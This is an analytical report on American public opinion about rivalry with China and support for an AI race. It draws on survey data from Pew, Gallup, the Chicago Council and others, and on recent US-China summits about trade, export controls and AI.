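# American public opinion on rivalry with China and support for an AI arms race

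## What an AI race with China is, and how opinion about it is measured

American presidents, officials and technology executives often argue that the United States has to develop artificial intelligence quickly because China will otherwise do so first. They assume that Americans want their country to win such a contest and would put up with the burdens for years. Pollsters have asked Americans about China for decades, but about competition in AI for only a few years. The evidence on that assumption is scattered across surveys with different questions and samples.

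An AI race is a competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable AI first. It becomes an AI arms race when each side speeds up for military or strategic advantage because it fears the other's gains. The two can look alike from outside, but a country racing for profit or prestige would keep going even if its rival gave up. Someone who tells a pollster that the United States should lead in AI has endorsed a race, but not necessarily an arms race.

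President Donald Trump has said the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Pew also notes that Joe Biden stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries like China, which might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the arms-race definition in November 2026, when he argued that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

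Technology executives also talk about beating China, but they use the idea to argue for different policies. At a May 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft argued for more computing power and light regulation. A few months earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had cited the contest with China to argue for tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has opposed such controls.

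### US policy toward China since 2017

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) dates the current framework of "great power competition" to the first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy. Biden kept the framework and summed up his approach as "invest, align, compete", which meant investing at home, aligning with allies, and competing with China while cooperating where interests overlapped. In October 2022 his Commerce Department imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. While most of the rest of the policy was meant to speed the United States up, the controls were meant to slow China down, because training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of these chips.

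Trump's second administration began with high tariffs and further limits on chips, then started to bargain. In August 2025 it extended a suspension of its heightened tariffs until November 10 but kept a 10% tariff in place, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea that October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's commitments, which include stopping the flow of fentanyl ingredients and dropping controls on rare earth exports. In return, the United States delayed until November 2026 a new export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. This made an export control part of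 a trade deal, although officials had defended such controls as a matter of national security.

The Supreme Court later struck down a core part of the tariffs. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) reports that when the two leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, they did not extend the tariff truce but set up new bodies to manage trade and investment. They met a third time in Washington in September and a fourth in Shenzhen on November 19. By then they had extended the truce to January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

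### What the meetings settled about AI

The Trump-Xi summit in Beijing produced little agreement on AI, and the two governments describe even that differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted" and noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Bessent, however, spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, a remark that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) treats as a significant and neglected result.

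The Washington meeting produced firmer plans. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," so the talks are not limited to future systems more capable than people. The fact sheet also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council's version, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), matches the American text almost word for word but uses "AI" throughout.

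Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the threshold for using the channel is or what a notification would contain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the dialogue, writing in a post that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

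Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This extends an idea that Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how far the new agreement goes, because Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" in a single sentence quoted by AsiaOne. A drone strike on one vehicle might be covered by the first phrase but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved again to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

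Mutual limits are limits on AI that both countries accept. The Shenzhen understanding, which concerns the use of AI in war, is the nearest thing to a mutual limit so far. The two countries now have a phone line, but nothing their leaders have announced restricts how capable a system either country may build, or how quickly.

### Five conditions for a race that lasts

A race is politically sustainable if it can keep enough support from voters, both parties and leaders to continue for years, including when people feel its downsides. This definition has five conditions.

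1. The public supports the goal. Enough Americans have to want their country to lead in AI, and to want it for more than the length of a survey interview.
2. The public accepts the costs, which might include higher electricity bills, public spending, lost jobs or greater risk of an accident. Trade shows how support can drain away here. In 2021, 57% of Americans backed large cuts in trade with China even at greater cost to consumers. After several years of high inflation, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 34% in 2025.
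3. The two parties agree. A race would outlast any one president or Congress, and a party that campaigned against it could end it on taking power.
4. Leaders agree. Foreign policy leaders are the officials, congressional staff, researchers, journalists and others who make or shape foreign policy. They draft the budgets and the export rules, and many voters take their view of distant matters from politicians they trust.
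5. The issue has enough salience to affect votes. Salience is the weight an issue has when people vote or judge politicians. Support without it gives a member of Congress little reason to defend the race against constituents who are angry about a data center.

The fifth condition is the most debatable. If people don't vote based on AI, leaders who want a race can pursue one, and the policy could last for quite a while. But it would be fragile, because its survival would depend on voters not noticing the costs. A policy also doesn't collapse as soon as one condition fails. The continuity between Trump's first term and Biden's rested on agreement between the parties and among leaders, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs concluded in 2025 that the public no longer shared that consensus.

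### Who asks the questions

Most of the evidence comes from five polling programs, which do not all recruit respondents in the same way. For a probability panel, the pollster draws home addresses at random, invites people who live there to join, and surveys the members repeatedly, usually online. Because each household has a known probability of selection, statisticians can calculate how far a result is likely to be off by chance alone. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. Pollsters weight the answers from both kinds of panel, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. With an opt-in panel, the weights must also correct for whatever made people sign up, and no formula can show whether they do.

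Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization, surveys Americans through its own probability panel, the American Trends Panel. It surveyed 3,488 adults for its study of the AI race in June 2026, and it regularly asks how favorably Americans see China. The Chicago Council, a think tank, has polled on foreign policy for about fifty years and now uses KnowledgePanel, a probability panel that the company Ipsos runs. Since 2006 the Council has asked respondents whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of China's power.

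In the autumn of 2026, the Council and the Brookings Institution ran a separate survey on China. *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,022 of 1,536 respondents, or 66.5%, completed it. That rate covers only people already on the panel, and most households invited to join such a panel never do. Ipsos weighted the sample by sex, age, race, education, region, income and language, but not by party. The share of Republicans can therefore vary slightly between surveys, which matters because Republicans and Democrats differ on this subject.

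Gallup has long telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen adults each February to ask, among other things, how they view China and which country they consider America's greatest enemy. The survey's strength is its long record. YouGov polls an opt-in panel every week with *The Economist*, so it can measure reactions to a summit within days.

The Reagan Institute, part of the late president's foundation, began its survey in 2018 and now runs it twice a year. In *American Views on Global Leadership*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations panel, the institute's director, Roger Zakheim, says it was started because, as a congressional staffer, he had heard members of Congress assert without evidence what "the American people" believed about defense. Reagan Institute's *Summer Survey* (2026) combines 501 telephone interviews, 903 from an online panel and 151 by text message. The total of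 1,555 includes an extra 301 Republicans under 30 who identify with the Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. The stated margin of ±2.5 points is what a purely random sample of 1,555 would give. It appears to make no allowance for weighting, and the published method does not include how the online panel recruits its members, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Survey dates also matter. The Reagan Institute began interviewing eleven days after the Beijing summit ended. The Chicago Council-Brookings survey opened on September 25, the day Xi ended his visit to Washington, and closed on October 5, before both the midterm elections and Shenzhen. Relations may have been unusually warm at the time.

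### How large a change has to be

Kafura and colleagues report a margin of error of ±3.1 points and a design effect of 1.033, which means that weighting increased the variance of a result by 3.3% compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

Take a question on which half the country says yes. The variance of one person's answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest it can be, which is why pollsters use this case. Dividing by the number of respondents and multiplying by the design effect gives the variance of the survey's percentage, and the square root of that is its standard error:

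√(1.033 × 0.25 / 1,022) = 0.0159, or about 1.6 points

The result will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The standard error here is 1.59 points, so that range is 3.1 points either way. Weighting reduces this survey's precision very little, leaving it as precise as an unweighted random sample of about 989 people.

A change between two surveys carries the error of both. The errors are independent, so their squares add. The Chicago Council's 2025 survey had 2,148 respondents, a design effect of 1.07 and a margin of ±2.2 points. For a comparison with the 2026 survey the margin is therefore

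√(3.1² + 2.2²) = 3.8 points

A three-point shift between them could easily be chance. A four-point shift is borderline, especially because published percentages are rounded, and a five-point shift is fairly safe to treat as real. The threshold rises to 4.4 points between two surveys the size of the 2026 one.

Support for restricting Chinese students in the United States fell from 46% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 in the Chicago Council's surveys. If the 2024 sample was about as large as the 2025 one, a change has to exceed 3.1 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and this one does. In the Reagan Institute's surveys, the share of Americans who want their country to be more engaged in the world and take the lead fell from 64% in November 2025 to 61% in June 2026. Even at the stated margins of error, that change would need to be about 3.5 points, so opinion may not have changed.

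A change within one party has to be much larger than a change in the full sample to stand out from chance. If Democrats make up a third of the 2026 sample, or about 340 people, the margin of error for their answers is 5.4 points, and a change since 2025 would have to reach roughly seven points. About one in twenty comparisons will pass such a test even when opinion hasn't changed, and a long survey report can contain dozens of comparisons. These figures also leave out errors from question wording, which can be larger than the margins themselves.

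## How threatening Americans find China

Americans find China less threatening than they did in 2023 or 2024, but they still think worse of it than they did in 2018. Support for an arms race depends on fear of the rival, so Americans have less reason to support one as their fear of China declines. The size of that decline varies by question, because pollsters ask separately whether China is an enemy, whether respondents like it and how dangerous it is, and the answers have not all changed in the same way.

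### Enemy, competitor or partner

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether China is, on balance, a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. According to its *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), the share answering "enemy" fell from 42% in spring 2024 to 28% in January 2026. Most of the net shift went to "competitor", which rose from 50% to 60%, while "partner" rose from 6% to 10%. People who see China as a competitor can want to beat it in AI without believing that their safety depends on winning.

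The answers can also change quickly. In January 2022, 35% of Americans called China an enemy. That fell to 25% in March, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and rose to 38% a year later. Russia may have made China seem less threatening by comparison for a while. The latest figure is not a record low, and one crisis could reverse the recent decline.

Other wordings give broadly similar results. In a February 2026 survey with four options, AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC, found that 44% considered China "not friendly but not enemies", while 23% called it friendly or a close ally. That leaves at most a third for "enemies", compared with 41% for Russia. In a March survey described in Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 37% called China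 a "rival", 21% called it an "adversary", and another 21% said they didn't know.

### How far opinion has recovered

Pew Research Center and Gallup both recorded their lowest share of favorable views of China in 2023. The first two columns of percentages in the table come from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026), except the 2020 "enemy" figure, which comes from Pew's full results. The last two columns come from Gallup, which asks respondents to name the greatest enemy without giving them a list of countries.

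| Year | Favorable view | China is an enemy | Favorable view (Gallup series) | China is the greatest enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38% (phone) | | 53% | 11% |
| 2019 | 26% (phone) | | 41% | 21% |
| 2020 | 19% | 26% (phone) | 33% | 22% |
| 2021 | 21% | 34% | 20% | 45% |
| 2022 | 16% | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| 2023 | 14% | 38% | 15% | 50% |
| 2024 | 16% | 42% | 20% | 41% |
| 2025 | 21% | 33% | 29% | |
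| 2026 | 27% | 28% | 34% | |

Pew Research Center moved its American surveys from the telephone to its online panel in 2020 and cautions against comparing results from the two methods. It used both that spring, and 27% of telephone respondents viewed China favorably, compared with 19% online. If a gap of that size still exists, the 27% who viewed China favorably online in 2026 would correspond to about 35% by telephone, close to the 38% recorded in 2018. Gallup has polled by telephone throughout, so its series is the better guide to the whole period. It shows a much less complete recovery, with favorable views falling 38 points between 2018 and 2023 and rising 19 points since.

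The greatest-enemy question is weaker evidence about China, because each person names only one country. In 2018, 51% named North Korea. When China's share fell nine points in 2024, Iran's rose seven, and Gallup linked Iran's rise to months of news about its support for the Houthis, a rebel group in Yemen. Axios (2023) reported that on a similar question, about the greatest threat to the United States, 24% named China in 2019 and 50% did in 2023. By 2025 the share was 42%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of allies and threats*, with China still first and well ahead of Russia at 25%.

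### The thermometer and the critical threat question

The Chicago Council asks people to rate countries from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). China averaged 32 in 2022, 26 in August 2024 and 35 in October 2025. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports an average of 39 for July 2026, the highest since 2020.

The figure for August 2024 needs checking, because the Chicago Council on Global Affairs gave it as 24 in its 2025 report. Its original report, Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low* (2024), has 26, as does Kafura's. The party averages show where the difference comes from. The 2024 and 2025 reports agree that Democrats gave China 29, but the first has independents at 27 and the second at 22. The margins of error in the 2024 report imply a sample of about 30% Republicans, 34% Democrats and 36%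 independents. With Republicans at 20, the two versions work out as

0.30 × 20 + 0.34 × 29 + 0.36 × 27 = 25.6

0.30 × 20 + 0.34 × 29 + 0.36 × 22 = 23.8

The total of 24 is based on a different number for independents, so it is not a misprint. That number may come from another of the three surveys the Council ran that August. The better figure is 26, since both the original report and the latest one give it. This means China has gained 13 degrees in two years, not 15.

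The Council also asks how serious a threat various developments pose to vital US interests, with "critical" as the most serious answer. In 2023, 58% called China's development as a world power a critical threat, the highest share since the question began in 1990 (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2023). The share fell to 53% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 could be chance, but the eight-point drop over two years is too large for that.

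Kafura reports that in July 2026, 41% of Americans called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat, down from 48% in 2024 and 52% in 2022. This question is narrower than the one behind the 50% figure, so the 41% does not continue that series, but both series are falling. Americans now worry at least as much about AI as about China. El Baz and Bach (2026) found in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* that half consider AI a critical threat over the next decade.

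### What kind of threat people mean

When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked in March 2026 which was the greater threat to the United States, 56% chose China's growing economic power and 29% chose its growing military power, while 13% said China was no threat. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents chose economic power. The Council suggests that people are more likely to see China as an equal in economic strength than in military strength. In 2025, a third of Americans thought China had the stronger economy, but only 11% thought it had the stronger military.

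On other questions, more Americans see a critical threat in China's military power or territorial ambitions than in its economy. When Gallup asked about each kind of power separately in February 2024, 63% called China's military power a critical threat and 51% said the same of its economic power. A year earlier the figures were 66% and 64%, so concern about military power fell less. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2024 that 33% saw economic competition from China as a critical threat, compared with 48% for China's territorial ambitions.

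Two years of argument about tariffs may explain part of this difference, but the question wording probably explains more. People rating threats one at a time can call a war critical because it would be catastrophic, even if it seems unlikely. If asked to choose one threat, the same people may pick the one that already affects jobs and prices. Americans are probably more receptive to an AI race for economic advantage than to one for military advantage, but by a smaller margin than 56 to 29.

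Americans also worry about what China does inside the United States. Reagan Institute (2026) found that 82% were concerned about China's role in the flow of fentanyl, 81% about its spying on Americans, 80% about its purchases of American land, and 79% about technology theft and unfair trade. Slightly fewer were concerned about its military build-up (75%) or a takeover of Taiwan (74%). China becoming the world's biggest economy ranked at or near the bottom of the list for both adults under 30 and those 65 and over. Americans seem to worry more about China cheating in trade and technology than about the size of its economy. China building more advanced AI than the United States ranked around the middle for both age groups, with 62% of the younger and 84% of the older concerned.

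The Reagan Institute concludes that both parties see the threat from China "with remarkable clarity". This is compatible with the falling alarm in other polls, because the questions measure different things. Few people will say that they are unconcerned about fentanyl or foreign spies, whatever they think of China as a whole. Among Democrats, 85% were concerned about China's role in the fentanyl trade, yet in January only 14% had called China an enemy. The Institute's percentages also come from a single summer, and concern can be high even after it has fallen. The percentages do show that specific grievances against China remain common in both parties, and a politician could draw on these grievances to defend an AI arms race.

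### Why views have warmed

Pollsters and commentators have offered several explanations for why Americans' views of China have warmed. The published results compare public opinion at different times but don't show why individuals changed their minds, so the best test of an explanation is whether it fits when views changed and in which groups.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs argued in 2025 that Democrats who had accepted competition with China under Biden were less comfortable with Trump's version, and that his tariffs had pushed people away from competition. The most recent changes fit that argument. Silver and Clancy found that favorable views of China rose eight points among Democrats and two among Republicans between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The share calling China an enemy fell from 22% to 14% among Democrats and from 45% to 44% among Republicans.

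But while reaction against Trump is a good explanation for Democrats' warming toward China since spring 2025, it doesn't explain earlier changes in opinion well. The warming began before the 2025 trade war. China had regained 14 of its 19 points in the Gallup series by early February 2025, when Trump had been back in office for only a few weeks and tariffs were far below their later peak of 145%. Republicans also moved more than Democrats at first. The share of Republicans calling China an enemy fell from 59% to 45% in the year to spring 2025, while the share of Democrats fell from 28% to 22%. Trump's first trade war didn't improve opinion of China either, which worsened in both parties between 2018 and 2019.

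There is much data on prices, but most of it concerns tariffs rather than China. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of Americans put inflation and the cost of living first in deciding their vote, more than any other issue. In Council polling, 76% also said that tariffs on Chinese imports had been bad for the cost of living. That belief gives people a reason to want the tariffs removed, but not obviously a reason to like China. Opinion of China was close to its worst in 2021 and 2022, when prices were rising fastest.

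Worry about problems at home may also help explain why fewer Democrats and independents call China's rise a critical threat. In the Council's 2025 survey, both groups named weakening democracy and government corruption as their top threats, well ahead of dangers from abroad. Domestic worries are a weaker explanation for their warmer feelings toward China.

Exposure to Chinese culture is the explanation with the least evidence. Jin and Kafura (2026), in *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, suggest that social media have made contact with Chinese culture ordinary for young Americans, some of whom joke about being in "a very Chinese time" of their lives. Their surveys did not measure that exposure. They found that the share of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, who see China's rise as a critical threat fell from 50% in 2020 to 34% in 2025, while older generations grew more alarmed and then partly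 calmed down. Culture may be part of the reason for this difference. But from 2023 to 2025 the share also fell by eight points among baby boomers, compared with five among millennials, and Chinese social media trends seem an unlikely cause of that.

Trump's voters had not warmed to China by early 2026, though they should have warmed the most if his friendlier tone toward Xi were responsible for the wider warming. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026) reported that 18% of Republicans viewed China favorably in February, down from 23% a year earlier, even though the two leaders had met in South Korea in between. Each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a rise.

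The tone may have mattered more after the Beijing summit in May. Republicans gave China 31 on the Council's thermometer in July, up from 20 in 2024, though the two readings don't show how much of the rise came after the summit. The Reagan Institute found after the summit that 59% of Republicans thought Trump's approach to China was about right, but they can approve of his diplomacy without liking China any better.

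Part of the warming may have little to do with American politics. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 45,000 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026 and found that opinion of China was generally improving and had partly recovered from its pandemic lows. Resentment over COVID-19 may be fading. But Trump's tariffs also hit many of those countries, so a worldwide reaction against him could produce the same pattern.

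Measuring from February 2023 also somewhat exaggerates the change in American opinion. Gallup took its record-low reading that month, amid heavy coverage of the Chinese surveillance balloon the United States had just shot down, and some recovery was likely once the coverage faded.

### The dislike that remains

Most Americans still view China unfavorably, with 71% doing so in Silver and Clancy's March 2026 figures and 61% in Gallup's February figures. Even the improved thermometer score of 39 is colder than the neutral 50. Silver and Clancy's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026) describes feelings on a separate thermometer question in September as warmer than in 2021 but cold overall. In March, 71% had little or no confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, and 78% told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that China wants to play a dominant role in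 the world.

Americans' dislike of China has become milder. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans had a very unfavorable opinion of China and 39% a somewhat unfavorable one. By 2026 those figures were 29% and 41%. Leaders who present AI as a contest with China can still count on an audience that dislikes the country, but much of that audience no longer dislikes it strongly.

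## Cooperation, war and the idea of a new Cold War

Most Americans dislike China, but more than half would rather cooperate with it than try to limit its power. In 2024, most wanted to limit its power. Few people seem firmly attached to either policy, but the public's desire to avoid a war is much firmer.

### Engagement or limiting

In its main question on China, the Chicago Council asks whether the United States should "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or "actively work to limit the growth of China's power". *Do Republicans and Democrats Want a Cold War with China* (Smeltz and Kafura, 2020) reports that two-thirds of Americans preferred engagement from 2006 through 2019. That majority disappeared in 2020 and returned in 2025.

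| Year | Engagement | Limiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 47% | 49% |
| 2024 | 40% | 55% |
| 2025 | 53% | 44% |
| 2026 | 57% | 40% |

The 13-point rise in support for engagement between 2024 and 2025 is far too large to be due to chance. The four-point rise since then is just outside the margin of error, if the 2026 sample was about as large as the previous one.

Different people seem to have moved each year. In 2025 support for engagement rose 19 points among Democrats and 12 among independents, but only five among Republicans. In 2026 the Republicans moved. Kafura reports that 61% of Republicans identify with the MAGA movement and that 63% of this group favor limiting China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favor engagement. If 3% of MAGA Republicans gave no answer, as in the full sample, then 34% of them chose engagement, and the figure for the whole party is

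0.61 × 34 + 0.39 × 57 = 43%

A year earlier it was 33%. Some Republicans may have been following their president's lead after the Beijing summit, as with their warmer thermometer rating that July.

### When people can choose both

In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs also asked a version of the question with a third answer, to cooperate with China when appropriate and limit its growth when appropriate. Fifty-five percent chose this answer, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents.

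When people were offered only two answers, engagement or limiting, 95% picked one of them. When they could also answer "both", at most 45% picked either of the original two. Assuming that both versions went to similar samples, about half the public will take a side only when there is no third answer. Republicans were not much firmer than anyone else. Given two answers, 67% of them chose limiting, but 52% chose both when they could. Even if that 52% included every Republican who had chosen engagement or given no answer (33% together), the other 19 points must have come from people who had chosen limiting, which is more than a quarter of them.

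The third answer is easy to give, because people with no view can pick it safely and almost no one objects to doing things when they are appropriate. But wanting both is also a coherent position, and it is close to US policy under Biden and Trump, who have both restricted China's access to chips while meeting its leader. In 2025, 68% of Americans supported a ban on selling sensitive high-tech products to China and 53% preferred engagement, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. These shares total 121%, so at least 21% of Americans must have held both views.

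People's views have therefore probably changed less since 2024 than the swing suggests. Many people who want some of each policy had to choose one, and they may have chosen based on recent news. A crisis could swing them back just as fast. Their flexibility also gives leaders a lot of freedom, since a president could claim majority support for either a chip ban or a summit.

Other pollsters get different numbers by offering different alternatives. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, found that 69% of registered voters wanted to work with China where interests align "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". Even someone who favors limiting China could reject trying to stop it "at every turn". When YouGov asked in May 2026 whether the United States should seek a closer or a more distant relationship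 with China, 35% said closer, 15% said more distant, and the other half chose neither. In a poll by the Searchlight Institute and Hart, which Responsible Statecraft cites, 50% favored improving relations and cooperating, and 40% favored limiting China's power. Cooperation leads in all of these polls, but the lead ranges from 10 points to more than 40, so the 57% figure shouldn't be given much weight by itself.

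### What people want from the relationship

Avoiding a military conflict is the goal Americans most often call very important. 69% did so in 2024 and 62% in 2025, when it was only four points ahead of keeping the US technological edge. Fewer people in 2025 gave the same rating to a trade agreement (46%), working with China on issues of common concern (43%), and promoting human rights and democracy in China (38%).

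The seven-point drop for avoiding conflict is larger than sampling error would explain. People may have come to see a war as less likely, and so preventing one as less pressing. There is no sign that they had become more willing to fight. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), respondents across the political spectrum still called avoiding conflict very important in the autumn 2026 survey by the Chicago Council and Brookings.

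The 43% for issues of common concern is a poor measure of support for arms control, because the Council gives both climate change and arms control as examples of such issues. A Republican who would welcome missile talks may be put off by the mention of climate. Only 23% of Republicans called this goal very important in 2025, compared with 66% of Democrats. But when the Council asked separately about arms control agreements with China in 2020, Smeltz and Kafura found majorities of both parties in favor. The two results are also compatible because supporting a policy is easier than calling it very important.

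The share of Americans who said that limiting China's global influence was a very important goal of US foreign policy fell from half in 2021 to 39% in 2025. Support is lower still when people have to choose among goals. *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (2025), by the Democratic-leaning advocacy group National Security Action, found that 30% of Republican voters, 27% of independents and 16% of Democrats put preventing China from becoming the dominant world power among their top five foreign policy goals. Voters' highest priorities for relations with China were protection from Chinese spying, cyberattacks and intellectual property theft, along with avoiding war and stopping fentanyl.

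### Whether Americans would fight over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is the most discussed way the two countries might end up at war. In July 2026, 38% of Americans told the Chicago Council that they would favor using US troops if it happened, down from 52% in 2021. But support was 26% in 2014 and 41% in 2020, so it has returned to roughly where it was just before the 2021 peak and is still well above its 2014 level.

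YouGov has found a similar decline with a question that doesn't mention troops. In 2023, 51% thought it more important to take a strong stand so that China doesn't take Taiwan by force, and 24% thought it more important to maintain good relations with China. By May 2026, 34% chose the strong stand and 36% chose good relations. In the same poll, 30% said the United States should use military force to help protect Taiwan in an armed conflict with China, 16% said the US military should stay out, and more than half gave neither answer.

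The war in Iran may have made Americans warier of fighting another war. Michigan Public (2026) cites a Chicago Council/Ipsos survey in which 65% said the war in Iran had been bad for US national security and 86% said it had been bad for the cost of living. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same people turned against defending Taiwan, and the timing of the decline in support for defending Taiwan is uncertain.

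Opposition to war in general only weakly predicts what people would say about a particular war. Morning Consult's *Cold War or Not, Americans’ Aversion to Direct Military Conflict With China* (2021) found that 59% of registered voters thought the US and China should avoid direct military conflict at all costs. Only 15% would have favored such a conflict even if the US military expected to win. Yet in the same year, 52% of adults told the Chicago Council that they would send troops to Taiwan. The surveys sampled slightly different populations, but the two majorities add up to more than 100%, so some people probably hold both views. After an actual invasion, support for sending troops could be much higher than 38% if a president argued for intervention, or it could fall as casualties became likely.

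People can want to avoid war without wanting fewer weapons. The Reagan Foundation (2025), the Reagan Institute's parent organization, found that 71% of Americans think peace is more likely when the US military is the strongest in the world. In the same survey, 44% said the military should be able to fight China and Russia at the same time. These views may matter more to the politics of an AI arms race than the figures on Taiwan. A government that presents military AI as a way to deter China can appeal to the same fear of war as its critics. The critics have to argue that the race itself makes war more likely, which is harder to do in a short speech.

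### Polls on a "new Cold War"

There is little direct evidence on whether Americans think a new Cold War with China has begun, or whether they would accept one. Commentators use the phrase far more often than pollsters do, and the most detailed poll on it, from Morning Consult, is five years old.

Morning Consult asked 1,999 registered voters in late 2021 whether the United States and China were in a cold war or in competition. Of these voters, 34% said the countries were in a cold war, 44% said that their economic, political and indirect military competition fell short of one, and 22% had no opinion. When asked who would win a cold war, 39% said neither country would, a larger share than picked the United States or picked China. In a separate survey by the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, 28% of Americans and 39% of Australians said that the United States and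 China were in a new Cold War.

Americans were much less friendly to China in late 2021 than they are now, so the share who see a cold war has probably not risen since. But a single event could raise it. In March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, Gallup's *Half of Americans Say U.S. Headed Back to Cold War* found that 50% thought the United States and Russia were heading back toward a Cold War. In February 1991, a quarter had thought the same about the Soviet Union.

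Some publications draw conclusions about a new Cold War that go further than their survey questions can support. Sagatelova and Guha write that voters "aren’t looking for a new Cold War", but they infer this from the 69% who would work with China where interests align. Smeltz and Kafura use the phrase in their title but measure support for engagement and for specific policies. Both inferences are reasonable, although many people during the original Cold War supported both containing the Soviet Union and negotiating with it.

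The Chicago Council also used its thermometer to measure Americans' feelings toward the Soviet Union, which averaged 34 degrees in 1978, 25 in 1982 and 31 in 1986. China's average of 26 in 2024 was about as cold as the Soviet average in 1982, one of the tensest points of the Cold War. By July 2026 China's average had risen to 39, warmer than all three Soviet averages. The Council did not poll online in the 1980s, so a difference of a few degrees means little, but Americans are clearly no longer colder toward China than they were toward the Soviet Union.

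The evidence that Americans fear war with China is somewhat better. National Security Action found in July 2025 that 70% of voters worried more about tensions escalating into direct conflict than about the United States failing to stand up strongly enough to China. The group campaigns for a less confrontational policy, and its question favored this answer by contrasting war with mere weakness. The group has also tested messages. Its *American Public Opinion on U.S.-China Policy* recommends one labeled "Coexistence/No Cold War" and warns that voters respond badly to calling China an "existential threat". The recommended message also promises to defend American interests and compete economically, so its appeal may have little to do with rejecting a cold war.

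Scholars disagree about what would happen if the public were to adopt the idea of a new Cold War. In *If Biden Wanted to Ease U.S.-China Tensions, Would Americans Let Him*, a June 2023 New York Times article, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer says that escalation on one side can lead to escalation on the other. On this view, a Cold War mentality in both countries could be self-fulfilling and make a clash over Taiwan more likely. Others quoted in the article think a Cold War framework could help keep tensions from leading to war. The polls don't show which view is right, but they suggest that American leaders who wanted a cold war would have to create public demand for it.

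### China as an equal power

EconoTimes reports that most respondents to the autumn 2026 survey believed China aims to replace the United States as the world's dominant power. They also thought China's political and economic system was effective at promoting innovation and growth. Technology and innovation were named as a factor in China's global influence by 88% of respondents, slightly more than named its economy or its military.

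Democrats and Republicans differ over whether they would accept China as an equal. Democrats in the survey already saw China as a technologically advanced equal, but they were divided over whether they were comfortable with it as a global power alongside the United States. Republicans thought China lagged behind overall, wanted it to stay behind, and were uncomfortable with it equaling or surpassing the United States. If Democrats are split and most Republicans are uncomfortable, a majority of the public is comfortable with parity only if independents are unusually comfortable with it.

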